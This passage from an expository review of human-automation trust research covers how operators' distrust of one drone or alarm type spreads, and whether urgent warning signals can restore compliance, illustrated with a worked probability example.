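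First choices also explained only a small part of later behaviour. Among the 198 online workers, the quality of the robot and the kind of explanation it gave accounted for 42% of the variation in later compliance, and adding the first choice raised this to 45%. In the third dataset, people's response to the recommendation immediately after the robot's first mistake predicted later compliance better. Those who followed that recommendation complied about 19 percentage points more often afterwards than those who did not.

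### Whether distrust spreads

An operator who distrusts one machine may start to distrust others like it. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024), a report for the news site PsyPost, describes a test by Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. The pilots used a cockpit simulator to monitor four drones, report any errors and choose one drone for a strike. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone.

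The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but it increased their workload. With only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest fall in trust, and Lyons says the result needs replication. The task also encouraged pilots to judge the drones separately, since they had to look for errors in each one. Giving the drones different names and suggesting different capabilities made no significant difference.

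Distrust may spread more easily when an operator can't identify the source of an error. The F-16 system combined readings from four drones into a single score. If one drone had a faulty sensor and the pilot saw only a series of wrong scores, the pilot would have reason to doubt all four drones. Inspecting each drone's readings might limit the distrust to the faulty one, but neither study tested this.

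Evidence is mixed on whether distrust of one type of message spreads to others from the same system. In the digit-search experiment described in the first section, false alarms made students rely less on the cues that meant "no threat". Manzey and colleagues found no obvious effect of this kind, although they did not design their experiments specifically to detect it.

### Whether urgency can overcome distrust

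Bliss's alarm experiment comes close to testing urgency against distrust, because it varied how urgent the alarms seemed and how many were true, and urgency mattered less than the share of true alarms. But many false alarms are not the same as distrust, as the chemical-plant experiments showed. A more direct test would measure operators' trust after a series of errors, then give them equally accurate warnings, some with calm signals and some with urgent ones.

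An urgent signal can give even a sceptical operator a good reason to comply, if the system uses it more often for true warnings than for false ones and the operator knows this. Suppose an operator correctly believes that only 5% of a system's warnings are true. With the costs given in the first section and no time to check, acting on a warning is worthwhile only if its chance of being true is above about 9%, so the operator should ignore the warnings. Suppose the system then starts using an urgent tone for 60% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. An urgent warning now has a 14% chance of being true, so the operator should comply with it. The remaining warnings each have about a 3% chance of being true.

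However, about six out of seven urgent warnings would still be false, so an operator who judged the tone only by its errors might soon distrust it too.

Organizations can also try to overcome distrust with rules. When misses are much more harmful than false alarms and operators can't check the alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with collision-avoidance advisories. The radar data from Europe show that such a rule doesn't guarantee the correct response.

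If there is time to check, an urgent signal could be useful without making the operator trust the system. In the chemical plant, operators stopped most of their checking only when they had a heavier workload as well as false alarms, so an urgent tone might prompt a busy operator to check. The tone would be most useful if it sounded rarely and the check took only a few seconds.
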